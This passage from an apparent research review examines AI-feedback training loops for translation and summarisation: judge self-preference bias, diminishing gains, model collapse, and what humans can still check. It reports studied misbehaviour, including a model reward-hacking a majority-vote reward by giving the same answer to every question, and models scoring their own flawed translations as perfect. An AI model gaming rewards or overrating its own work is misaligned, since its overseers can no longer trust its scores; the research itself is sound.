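None of these studies reports whether its starting model already wrote better than the human references, but the Reddit results allow a rough estimate. Human raters preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 79% of the time and to the starting model's 71% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those rates correspond to leads of about 1.3 and 0.9 points, which would put the starting model about 0.4 points ahead of the Reddit users, a win rate of roughly 60%. The rates for the human-feedback model, 80% and 73%, give nearly the same result.

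So PaLM 2 XS had probably overtaken its human references before the preference training began, and a model's labels then improved it about as much as people's labels did. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the case for letting models supply the preferences, and its result is favourable. But the references were quick summaries by forum users, and the estimate that the model had overtaken them doesn't correct for length. The translation loops started from models with at most 14 billion parameters, well short of systems like Gemini 2.5 Pro that had outscored professional translators.

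## Do models favour their own writing when they judge it?

Language models often choose their own writing when they compare it with someone else's, sometimes because it is better and sometimes because they can't tell which text is better and guess. When researchers accounted for both, they found only a small preference for the models' own translations and none for their own news summaries. But even a slight preference for a style can distort training, whether or not the judge wrote the text.

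### Why a self-win rate is not enough

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Suppose two models each compare 100 of their own summaries with another model's, and reliable human raters also pick the better summary in each pair.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Chose its own summary | 70 | 70 |
| Own summary was better | 70 | 50 |
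| Chose its own when it was worse | 7 | 22 |
| Rejected its own when it was better | 7 | 2 |

Both judges chose their own work 70% of the time. Judge A makes mistakes equally often in each direction, so it has no bias, while Judge B overrates itself by 20 points. Only comparing their choices with human verdicts shows this difference. If another model supplied those verdicts, its biases would affect the result.

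### Self-recognition in news summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) ran the best-known study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Using 1,000 news articles from each of XSum and CNN/DailyMail, they gave each judge pairs of summaries, one its own and the other either from a different model or the human reference. They asked the judge in one prompt which summary it preferred, and in another which it had written. They recorded the probability of each answer and averaged it over both orders of the summaries.

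| | Picked its own as the one it wrote: XSum / CNN | Picked its own as better: XSum / CNN |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% / 75% | 71% / 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% / 48% | 58% / 43% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51% / 51% | 51% / 51% |

Only GPT-4 strongly favoured its own summaries on both datasets. All three models favoured their own summaries most when the alternative was the human reference. That preference may have been partly correct, because those references are poor.

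Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of true quality, but they do have indirect evidence of bias. When two models compared their own summaries with each other's, their preferences for their own work added up to more than 100%. If one model's preference for its own summaries is 70% and the other's is 60% on the same pairs, they can't both be right. This doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether either recognises its own summaries.

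To test whether recognition causes preference, the researchers fine-tuned the models to identify their own summaries. After training on 500 XSum articles, GPT-3.5's recognition score on XSum rose from 54% to 90%, and its preference for its own summaries rose from 58% to 90%. Both scores also rose to about 75% on CNN articles, which GPT-3.5 had not trained on.

They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. In these models too, recognition and preference moved together, which the researchers take as support for their hypothesis. But after GPT-3.5 had trained on CNN articles to pick the longer summary, it picked its own only 17% of the time when asked which it had written and 19% when asked which was better. A simpler explanation may be that it learned one rule and applied it to any question about two summaries. If so, the experiment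 provides little evidence about why an ordinary model prefers its own work.

A more informative test involved no training. When the researchers labelled each XSum summary with its author, GPT-4 chose its own 73% of the time. When they swapped the labels, the rate fell to 32%. On CNN articles, the swap lowered the rate only from 94% to 89%. An author's name can therefore sway a judge, so developers should leave names out of the prompt.

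### How much of the bias is just bad judging?

GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases when the two summaries swapped places, and Llama 2 did so in 89%. Judges this inconsistent will often pick their own summary by chance, even when it is the worse one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*

They start with cases in which the judge's own output was worse than a rival's. They then replace it with a third model's output that also lost to that rival, and ask the judge again. If $s(a,b)$ is the probability that the judge votes for $a$ over $b$, the remaining self-preference is

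$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[s(y_{\text{own}}, y_{\text{rival}}) - s(y_{\text{third}}, y_{\text{rival}})\big].$$

Judge B in the invented example chose its own summary in 22 of the 50 cases where it was worse. If it also chose a third model's losing summary in 20 of those cases, self-preference could account for only two of the 22 votes.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, with 16 models and more than 37,000 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured bias exceeded it, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The table shows their figures for summaries and translations.

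| Judge and task | Votes for its own losing output | Difference from the control, in points |
|---|---|---|
| **News summaries** | | |
| GPT-4, CNN | 49% | −18 |
| GPT-4, XSum | 47% | −23 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN | 47% | −22 |
| GPT-3.5, XSum | 50% | −20 |
| **German–English translation** | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | +3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31% | +3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23% | +8 |

The negative figures mean that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more likely to vote for another model's losing summary than for their own. They aren't necessarily biased against their own writing, because the models that replaced GPT-4 in the control were newer, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and may have lost by less. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, and if it shares GPT-4's preferences, it may have counted some of GPT-4's undeserved wins as deserved. For translation, a panel of three other models supplied the verdicts,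 and human verdicts could change both results.

The translation judges were also small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the remaining self-preference of Qwen models rose from 3 points at 3 billion parameters to 19 at 72 billion. The figure for the largest model is based on only 50 wrong answers, but the steady rise is a reason not to assume that stronger models are free of this bias.

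The control changes the explanation for the wrong labels but not their number. Llama still gave its own worse translation a 42% chance of winning. But the cause matters for training, because random labelling errors partly cancel out, as in the RLAIF experiment, while errors from a consistent preference don't.

### Models that write and grade their own tests

A model can also favour itself through the texts it chooses to translate. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write test passages in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, translate all the passages into English and grade the translations. The researchers compared the rank each model gave itself with the average rank it got from the other two. A negative difference means the model ranked itself more favourably than the others did.

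| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the passages, and a separate metric graded | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Graded translations of human-written passages | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Wrote the passages and graded | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Each model's passages were repetitive in their own way. About 22% of Gemini's contained long runs of repeated phrases, and Gemini was generally better than the other models at cleaning these up when translating. A model that writes its own test can therefore have a real advantage on it that would not carry over to ordinary texts. The same could happen in training loops such as SynPO, where the model writes its own prompts.

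Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound each other, but the figures don't support adding the two together. All three models showed more bias when they did both jobs than when they only wrote the passages. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed less bias when they did both than when they only graded. The comparison is loose because the passages differed. The measure of bias is also imperfect, because it treats the other models' opinions as the truth. If Gemini really was the best translator and the others failed to notice, its correct judgement would count as bias.

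Grading bias almost disappeared for translation out of English. For Chinese–English, each model still gave its own translations the highest average score, but by no more than 0.05 points on a six-point scale. Nearly every translation scored close to the maximum, so there was little room for bias to raise a model's own scores. The evidence for self-preference in translation is therefore strongest for languages the models handle poorly, which also have the fewest human references.

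### When the score improves but the translation doesn't

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model keeps revising its own translations. Six models translated 100 sentences from each of four languages into English. For ten rounds, each model marked the errors in its translation and revised it, keeping a revision only if it gave the new version a higher score. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation.

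One graduate student checked 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models at the start and after round ten. By this measure, GPT-4 overrated its own translations by 8 points at the start and 15 at the end, and Gemini's error grew from 10 to 18. The translations had not measurably improved.

In one example, a researcher says that some four-month-old mice no longer have diabetes. GPT-4 translated this as saying that four rats had developed diabetes. At first, GPT-4 and the human rater both deducted 11 points. After two revisions, GPT-4 had reworded the sentence but kept the mistake, and it gave itself a perfect score, while the human rater still deducted 11 points. Revision did make the English more fluent, according to an automatic metric, and this may have helped mislead the models.

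This growing gap need not come from self-preference. A judge that makes only random errors will also overrate whatever it selects, because it tends to pick the versions it has scored too highly. The same applies to the researchers' test of self-rewarding, in which Llama 2 7B overrated a single translation of its own by 9 points, but overrated the one it chose as the best of 32 by 21 points. Choosing from 32 translations it hadn't written could have had a similar effect.

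Another experiment separates the effect of style from that of selection somewhat better. GPT-4 and Gemini graded translations by a different system, both too harshly. After each model paraphrased the translations in its own style, its scores became more generous relative to the quality of the translations. This was mainly because paraphrasing made the translations worse and the scores didn't fall to match.

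Llama 2 70B's overrating of its own work levelled off after the fifth round, while the smaller versions' kept growing. Larger Qwen models showed more self-preference, but the two studies measured different things, so their findings may not conflict. A larger model may make fewer mistakes overall while a greater share of those mistakes favours its own work.

### The post-editing puzzle

A judge can also prefer a style of translation that it did not produce. That may be why OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, ranked post-edited human translations far above those written from scratch, although human raters found the two about equally good. The two kinds were compared directly in only two language pairs, Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese. In both, post-edited translations came first and those written from scratch came fifteenth,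 so differences between languages can't explain the gap.

Besides a taste for literal translation, the paper suggests that the judge may have rewarded the extra polish of a corrected draft.

Post-editing can improve a machine draft. In *LocQE* (2026), annotators compared in-house English–German translations and preferred the human version 61% of the time and the machine's 14%. This helps explain why post-editing ranks high, but not why translation from scratch ranks low, which a taste for literal translation explains better.

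The judge's scoring instructions may also explain some of its apparent preference for literal translation. FACET adds up errors by severity, and a free translation gives the judge more places to suspect an error. People can reach similar verdicts when they rate accuracy separately. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) applied a more detailed human rating scheme to translations from the 2024 contest and found that machine translations scored higher than the human reference on accuracy.

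GPT-4.1-mini may also have favoured a related model. It ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 above Gemini 3.1 Pro in 18 of 21 language pairs. Human raters had scored the two models about equally in Kanojia and colleagues' pseudo-references, though on different documents. But the judge ranked OpenAI's small open model, GPT OSS 20B, near the bottom, so it did not favour the whole family regardless of quality.

### How a preference becomes a habit

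Suppose half of a model's summaries open with a sentence of background, which makes them neither better nor worse. When only one summary in a pair has such an opening, the judge picks it 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the opening is worth a score advantage of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. The ideal solution that DPO aims for multiplies probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of using the opening become

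$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times e^{0.405/0.1} \approx 57.$$

The share of summaries with the opening rises from 50% to about 98%. Training normally stops well short of this solution, so the real effect should be smaller. But a modest preference in the labels can lead the model to use the opening almost every time. Once almost every candidate has the opening, few pairs contain an alternative, so later rounds are unlikely to reverse the change.

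When judging a pool of human and machine translations, a model that favours its own writing will prefer its own style even when the human version is better. In self-rewarding training, the model writes every candidate, so recognising its own work gives it no reason to prefer one over another. The bias can still affect its choices if it comes from a preference for text the model finds probable, an explanation that Xu and colleagues mention from earlier research. The model would then choose its most typical candidates, and training would make it write that way more often.

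### Would another judge help?

When several models act as judges, researchers can leave out each model's judgements of its own work, as Liu and colleagues did when comparing summaries. Self-rewarding training can't do this, because the model judges only its own work.

A judge from another model family removes direct self-preference but may share the writing model's tastes. Roytburg and colleagues got almost the same results when they left models from the judge's own family out of the control, which suggests that judges didn't especially favour those models. But their control would also cancel out any taste that all the models share. Agreement between judges from different families is equally hard to interpret, since it could come from good judgement or from the same bias. In Egyptian Arabic, for instance, both of the language models that judged Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations gave them far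 higher scores than people did.

Model families are also less separate than their names suggest. Tencent used DeepSeek-V3 to judge Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model it had trained partly on DeepSeek-V3's own translations.

A panel of judges, like a combination of metrics, helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 30% of pairs, independently, a majority vote is wrong on about 22%. If all three are wrong on the same pairs, the vote is still wrong on 30%, and their agreement makes the labels look more reliable than they are. A panel can therefore offset one judge's preference for its own writing, but it does little to correct a preference that all the judges share.

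Developers could also paraphrase every candidate, which could hide its author but would introduce the paraphraser's style. Asking judges to reason before voting gave inconsistent results in the tests by Roytburg and colleagues, and seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu and colleagues got better results by giving the translating models feedback from an evaluator that could see the human reference. The feedback included the location, type and severity of each error, but not how to correct it. All three models tested then improved over five rounds, according to BLEURT, and GPT-4 correctly translated the sentence about the mice. BLEURT uses the same reference, so it may exaggerate the gain, but the human rater's deduction for that sentence also fell from 11 points to 1. This remedy requires a human translation reliable enough to expose the model's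 mistakes, even if it is not as well written as the model's own.

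## Why do the loops stall, and when do they make a model worse?

Training on a judge's choices tends to make a model's outputs better but also more alike, and similar outputs are harder to rank. Each round therefore usually improves the model less than the one before. If training continues, the model may start to exploit the judge's mistakes and get worse while its scores still go up.

### How much one round can gain

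Suppose a model writes $n$ candidate translations of a text and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. The candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of $s$ points. The correlation between the judge's score and true quality is $r$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that scores at random. Assume score and quality are jointly normal, so both follow bell curves and expected quality rises linearly with the score.

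A candidate whose score is $z$ standard deviations above average then has an expected quality $r \cdot s \cdot z$ points above average. The developer keeps the candidate with the highest $z$, so

$$\text{expected gain} = r \cdot s \cdot e_n,$$

where $e_n$ is the average value of the highest of $n$ standard normal numbers. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 2.34 for 64.

In an early round, $r$ might be 0.6 and $s$ might be 10. Keeping the best-scored of four candidates then gains $0.6 \times 10 \times 1.03$, or about 6 points. Later, with $r$ at 0.2 and $s$ at 3, the same procedure gains about 0.6 points. Choosing from 64 candidates instead of four would raise that to only 1.4 points and would require sixteen times as much writing and judging.

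This can happen even if the judge's errors stay the same size. If its score is the true quality plus a random error of about 13 points, $r$ is 0.6 when $s$ is 10 and falls to about 0.2 when $s$ is 3. Less variation in quality leaves less to gain and also makes the judge less reliable. When the errors are much larger than the differences in quality, halving those differences cuts the gain to about a quarter.

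The loop's own scores hardly show that it has stalled. In the example, the chosen candidate scores about 17 points above average in the early round and 14 in the later one, although the real gain falls by 90%. If the developer rescales scores within each group, as Tencent did for Shy-hunyuan-MT, even that small drop disappears, and the chosen candidate is 1.03 standard deviations above average in both rounds.

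A correlation of 0.2 is not unusually low for translation. In the UvA-MT test on 2025 contest translations, the best language-model judges had a pairwise score of about 0.3 for English–Russian, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.45. The best trained metric scored 0.05 for English–Chinese, which corresponds to an $r$ of 0.08. Noise in the human ratings makes both kinds of judge look worse than they are. But those translations came from many systems, and one model's own candidates are probably closer in quality.

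The formula describes the chosen text, not the trained model, which may learn only part of the difference or, with DPO, move beyond the best candidate. It also assumes $r$ stays positive. If the highest scores go to outputs that exploit a fault in the judge, as happens in over-optimisation, selection lowers quality.

### The gap between writing and checking

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this room for improvement directly. They define the generation-verification gap as

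$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f \text{ filtered by } g) - J(f),$$

where $f$ is the model that writes, $g$ is the model that checks and $J$ is average quality. The gain formula gives this gap for the simple case of keeping the best-scored candidate.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families wrote 128 answers to each question and checked every answer once. In the repeated experiments, Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters trained on their own filtered answers to school maths problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed in large and small models. A larger model may gain more per round, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to keep improving for longer.

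Two of the models improved more in the first round than the gap allowed. Fine-tuning had taught them to put their answers in the required format, so more of their correct answers counted. Some of SSR-Zero's gains in translation may have the same cause.

The size of the gap also depends on the task:

| Task and model | Accuracy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Qwen-2 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 at best |
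| Trivia, Qwen-2 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 at best |
| Small sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Small sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Models gained very little from filtering their own trivia answers, because checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. A sudoku can be checked by reading its rows and columns, but only the largest models did this well enough to benefit.

Song and colleagues did not test translation or summarisation, but both probably involve some checks that are easier than producing the text and some that require the same knowledge. A model can find a missing date by comparing the translation with the source. But it can't notice that it has misread an idiom unless it knows the idiom, in which case it would probably have translated it correctly. Self-training should therefore correct slips such as omissions more easily than errors caused by missing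 knowledge.

The gap grew when a stronger model did the checking and shrank when a stronger model did the writing, because the stronger writer's errors were harder to find. A model that already translates better than people therefore needs an even better judge to keep improving at the same rate. Combining different checks helped a little, raising Qwen-2 72B's gap from at most 2.5 points with any one check to 3.7 when an answer had to pass all three.

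Song and colleagues also conclude that very small models can't improve themselves. But with one kind of check, they measured a gap of 3.4 points for the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2, so the minimum size seems to depend on the method.

### Can a closed loop teach a model anything?

According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add information about where the data came from. A model that trains only on its own outputs and grades should therefore have nothing new to learn.

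Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the theorem but argue that a model can hold knowledge that it doesn't normally use. Suppose a model starts a sentence with "The" 60% of the time and with "There" 40% of the time. After "The", ten continuations are equally likely, so each of those sentences has a probability of 6%. After "There", one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that sentence has a probability of 36%.

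A program that always picks the most likely next word starts with "The" and produces a sentence with a probability of 6%. If the model instead samples ten sentences, there is a 99% chance that the 36% sentence is among them, and comparing the sentences' total probabilities will identify it. After training on that sentence, the model can write it without searching again. It already gave the sentence a high probability but would often have missed it, so the loop has improved its output without adding any information.

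Huang and colleagues call this process sharpening, which means training a model towards the answers it already rates highest. In their analysis, the rating is the model's own log-probability for the whole answer:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before training. They also show that the number of samples needed depends on how often the model produces its top-rated answer. If that happens once in a thousand attempts, a few samples per question will rarely include it.

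Their experiments support the idea for questions with checkable answers. Correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones for every model and task they examined. After training on the most likely of 50 answers, Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, improved its accuracy on competition maths by 19% relative to its usual word-by-word choice. On easier school maths, where probability was a less useful guide, the improvement was only 2%. These figures come from the best version saved during training, so they somewhat overstate the improvement.

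Choosing from more samples sometimes lowered accuracy. One reason was that each additional word lowers an answer's total log-probability, which favours short answers, and these left out useful reasoning. In translation and summarisation, the same bias would favour outputs that omit content. Dividing the log-probability by length reduces the bias and generally worked better in the experiments.

Sharpening can't improve a model further once it nearly always gives its top-rated answer. Further progress needs information from outside the model. The loops in translation and summarisation had some, because they used new source texts, grading instructions written by people, and models that had already learned from human work. The theorem does not rule out learning from any of these.

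### A guarantee that the model will agree with itself

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends this analysis to repeated rounds, again using the model's own log-probability as the reward. Its main result concerns the share of prompts on which the final model is still unsure, in the sense of giving its own top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs in each, that share is at most about

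$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = \sqrt{1/c}, \qquad B_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0 / q^{\,T-1}}, \qquad q = 1+\sqrt{nc}.$$

Here $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting model was, as the average of 1 divided by the probability of its top answer. The term $B_T$ shrinks exponentially over the rounds, so a poor start matters less and less. The paper presents this as the reason self-rewarding works, and notes that it fits the quick early gains and later plateau seen in experiments.

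The result relies on three assumptions. The model must be able to represent the ideal outcome of each update. The constant $c$, the lowest probability the model assigns to its top answer across all prompts and rounds, must be above zero. The top answer must always lead the runner-up by a margin $\gamma$ in log-probability.

The second assumption is strong because it covers the rounds still to come, and so assumes some of the stability that the theorem is meant to explain. It also makes the result nearly useless for long texts. If a model gives each word of its likeliest 100-word translation a probability of 0.9, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.00003. With $\delta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $c$ at that value, the bound guarantees nothing with fewer than roughly 15 million pairs per round, even ignoring the factors that the formula leaves out.

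A bigger limitation is that the formula has no term for quality, so a model that misreads an idiom the same way every time would still satisfy the guarantee.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer drives the probability of its most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. The outcome is almost the same as in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, but the two papers interpret it differently, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* titles its proposition "Model Collapse".

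### When agreement replaces correctness

The clearest example of such a loop going wrong is in maths. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the voting method, which took 32 of the model's answers to each problem and rewarded those that matched the most common one. As the model trained, its votes changed, and so did the standard for rewarding its answers.

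At first this worked well. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well at its peak as one trained with the correct answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy on new problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

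Giving the same answer every time is the best possible strategy under this reward, because identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions. When asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for a question about a spinning wheel and then answered 0, and both answers earned full reward.

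Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. One per cent of the hard set, about 174 problems, was enough.
- They took the majority votes from the starting model and kept them fixed. Training stayed stable and did about as well as with votes that changed.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify by how strongly the model's answers agreed. The model then kept improving through three passes over the data.

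The result with fixed votes suggests that updating the judge had little benefit and risked collapse. Later safeguards are also meant to detect when an incorrect majority is taking over. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the reward still comes from the model's own answers, so it can't independently guarantee that they are correct.

In translation, a reward based only on agreement between candidates doesn't depend on the source, so a model that translated every text as "Good morning" would earn a perfect score. A judge that reads the source should reject such a model. The semantic-voting experiments probably avoided this problem because they labelled one fixed set of candidates and trained once, which resembles the remedy with fixed votes.

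A loop may stall even when its judge is reliable. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on the original examples and on the models' own solutions to medical questions, keeping only solutions that reached the known correct answer. The results were still often disappointing, and self-training could make the model worse.

One reason was that most correct solutions were to easy questions. For more than 500 of the roughly 8,300 questions, the 7-billion-parameter model produced no correct solution in ten attempts. When the attempts at a question are all right or all wrong, $s$ in the gain formula is zero, and even a perfect judge has nothing to choose between. Many accepted solutions were also repetitive, and training on those lowered accuracy.

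Zhong and colleagues got better results by reusing failed attempts in which the model had reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. But the method requires a known correct answer, which translation and summarisation rarely have.

In *S³Gym* (2026), models played text-based games, judged their own moves without seeing the game's score, and then trained on that experience. The results were similarly uneven, with models improving a great deal at some games and getting much worse at others.

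### Model collapse and the original data

Model collapse is a loss of quality and variety caused by training repeatedly on model-made data, and it can happen even without a judge. Suppose one text in a thousand uses a certain phrase, and a model that copies those frequencies perfectly writes 1,000 new texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. In that case, a next model trained only on those texts has no examples of the phrase to learn from or pass on.

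In the best-known experiment, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned a small Meta model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, 2024). They had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated this. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text gave a perplexity of 34, and training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points.

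Later models produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, along with some that it would never have produced. By the fifth generation, the model continued a passage about church towers by describing something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

Part of this narrowing may have come from beam search, which the researchers used to produce the text. Beam search keeps only the most likely continuations, so it removes unusual wording before training begins. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

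In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers keep all the original data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, then had each model write a dataset for the next. Errors increased from one generation to the next when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old. The models that lost their old data deteriorated faster with more cautious sampling, which makes text less varied.

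They also explain the difference with a simplified linear model. If each dataset replaces the last, every generation adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the newest dataset makes up only $1/i$ of the total in generation $i$, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks as $1/i^2$. The sum

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots$$

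never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow.

Keeping the original data therefore protects well against complete collapse, but it doesn't mean that adding model-made data is useful. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which a model trained on accumulated data was still worse than one trained only on real data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved broad differences such as gender, but details such as glasses tended to disappear.

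### What selection changes

The results on model collapse don't show that these loops must fail, because preference training differs from those experiments. A judge selects the outputs, the model learns from bad examples as well as good ones, and DPO penalises it for moving far from its starting point. A translation also has to match its source, which restricts it far more than the opening of a Wikipedia article restricts the next sentence.

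Selecting which model-made data to train on can prevent collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that, under certain conditions, checking the data is enough to keep it useful. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) adds that an imperfect checker can improve or degrade a model, depending on the checker's bias, how strictly it filters and how much data there is.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed repeated selection mathematically. In each round, a model produces $K$ outputs, someone picks one according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. If $r(x)$ is the reward behind those choices and $r_*$ is the highest reward available, then

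$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\big[e^{r(x)}\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_t\big[e^{r(x)}\big] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\text{Var}_t\big[e^{r(x)}\big]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

The guaranteed improvement depends on the variance of the reward, which is the square of its spread. This matches the gain formula for a noisy judge, where smaller differences in quality reduce the gain twice over. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the variance eventually vanishes and every output gets the highest reward. The proof works for any reward, so if the judge prefers literal translations, the model would end up producing only the most literal ones.

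They also found that $t$ rounds of selection from a very large pool are equivalent to one round of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of $\beta = 1/t$, so the penalty effectively weakens with every round. In the earlier example, a judge chose summaries with a background opening 60% of the time. Each round of this selection multiplies the odds of such an opening by 1.5, and ten rounds multiply them by about 57, the same result as training once with $\beta = 0.1$.

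Mixing reference data into every round limits how far the model moves from where it started, while the reward still improves. If the model already writes better than its human references, adding them could lower quality. But the theory allows the reference data to come from the starting model, so a developer could preserve variety by mixing in that model's outputs instead of weaker human translations.

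Having people make the choices doesn't fully solve the problem. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses what happens when model output changes people's tastes. In this analysis, preferences can drift along with the model and variety can collapse, though suitable reference data helps to stabilise both. For example, readers who get used to machine translations might begin to find freer human ones strange.

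### Measuring the loss of variety

Self-training can make a model's answers less varied while improving its accuracy on a single attempt. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 5% of the time. Its average accuracy on a single attempt is 32.5%. With 50 attempts at each question, its chance of answering correctly at least once averages about 96%. If self-training makes the model always get the first question right and the second wrong, its single-attempt accuracy rises to 50%, but its average chance of success within 50 attempts falls to 50%.

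Song and colleagues measured this change in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Over successive rounds, the model became more likely to solve a maths problem when given a few attempts, but less likely when given many. They suggest that it failed to recognise its rare correct answers, so training removed them. Shafayat and colleagues saw a more extreme version when they trained a model on the 30 problems of a maths competition. For nearly every problem, the model ended up giving the same answer on every attempt, yet its accuracy remained high.

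The closest evidence for translation is the roughly 150-fold narrowing that Lyu and colleagues measured in a model that marked errors rather than translating. Preference training probably narrows translations and summaries too, but none of these studies measured by how much over several rounds.

Someone who needs one accurate translation of a manual may not mind if the model always writes the same one. Losing variety matters more when a text has several good translations for different readers, or when the developer wants to train for another round. Developers can check for this by setting aside some source texts, generating several translations of each after every round and comparing them. If the translations have become nearly identical, another round of choosing between them is unlikely to help, even if the judge's scores are still rising.

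## What can people still check when the model writes better than they do?

People can check many details of a translation or summary that they couldn't have written themselves, especially if a model points out possible flaws. They are much less reliable at choosing between two good versions. Some decisions depend on who will use the text and why, so they remain with people however well the model writes.

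### Skill and authority

Suppose a German hospital leaflet contains "Eine Operation ist nicht unbedingt nötig" (surgery isn't strictly necessary). A model translates it correctly, but a rater with weak German prefers "Surgery is absolutely unnecessary", because *unbedingt* on its own can mean "absolutely". The rater is wrong about the German, and the mistake could mislead a patient. On questions of skill like this one, the better judge should decide, even if it is a model.

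Suppose a bank wants a German version of "Please send us your documents". One candidate addresses the customer with the formal *Sie* and the other with the informal *du*. Both are accurate and natural. A model may have learned that most German banks use *Sie*, but it can only predict what this bank will want. The bank has the authority to choose, so if it has decided on *du*, the model's better German doesn't make *Sie* the right answer.

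The same goes for dialect, audience and the purpose of a summary. Patients and regulators need different things from a summary of the same drug trial, so a point that belongs in one may be clutter in the other. For its 2026 contest, WMT proposed giving systems instructions on formality, terminology and style, such as keeping the drawn-out spelling of "yuhuuuuuu". Ignoring an instruction would count as a translation error.

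Sometimes a correct translation depends on a fact that only the user knows. "I was happy" doesn't reveal the writer's gender in English, but its usual translations into Russian and Serbian do. Kocmi and colleagues report that when systems in the 2025 contest translated 1,000 Amazon reviews, most favoured masculine forms. Even systems that used masculine and feminine forms about equally overall guessed differently for different kinds of product. Better Russian wouldn't solve this problem. The system has to prompt the user for the gender, or someone has to set a default.

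A preference pair doesn't record why the judge preferred one translation. If a judge picks a German translation that uses the formal *Sie*, training treats formality as if it were quality. Developers can reduce this confusion by first checking whether each candidate follows the user's instructions, then asking which translation is better.

### How well do raters agree?

For most language pairs in the 2025 contest, all the annotators scored the same set of translations, so the organisers could measure how closely their scores correlated. The table shows some of these correlations alongside the highest and lowest average scores among the translations, including the human one.

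| From English into | Agreement | Highest and lowest average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 0.17 | 9.8 and 0.5 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 88.4 and 70.5 |
| Japanese | 0.28 | 89.2 and 67.8 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 90.3 and 79.8 |
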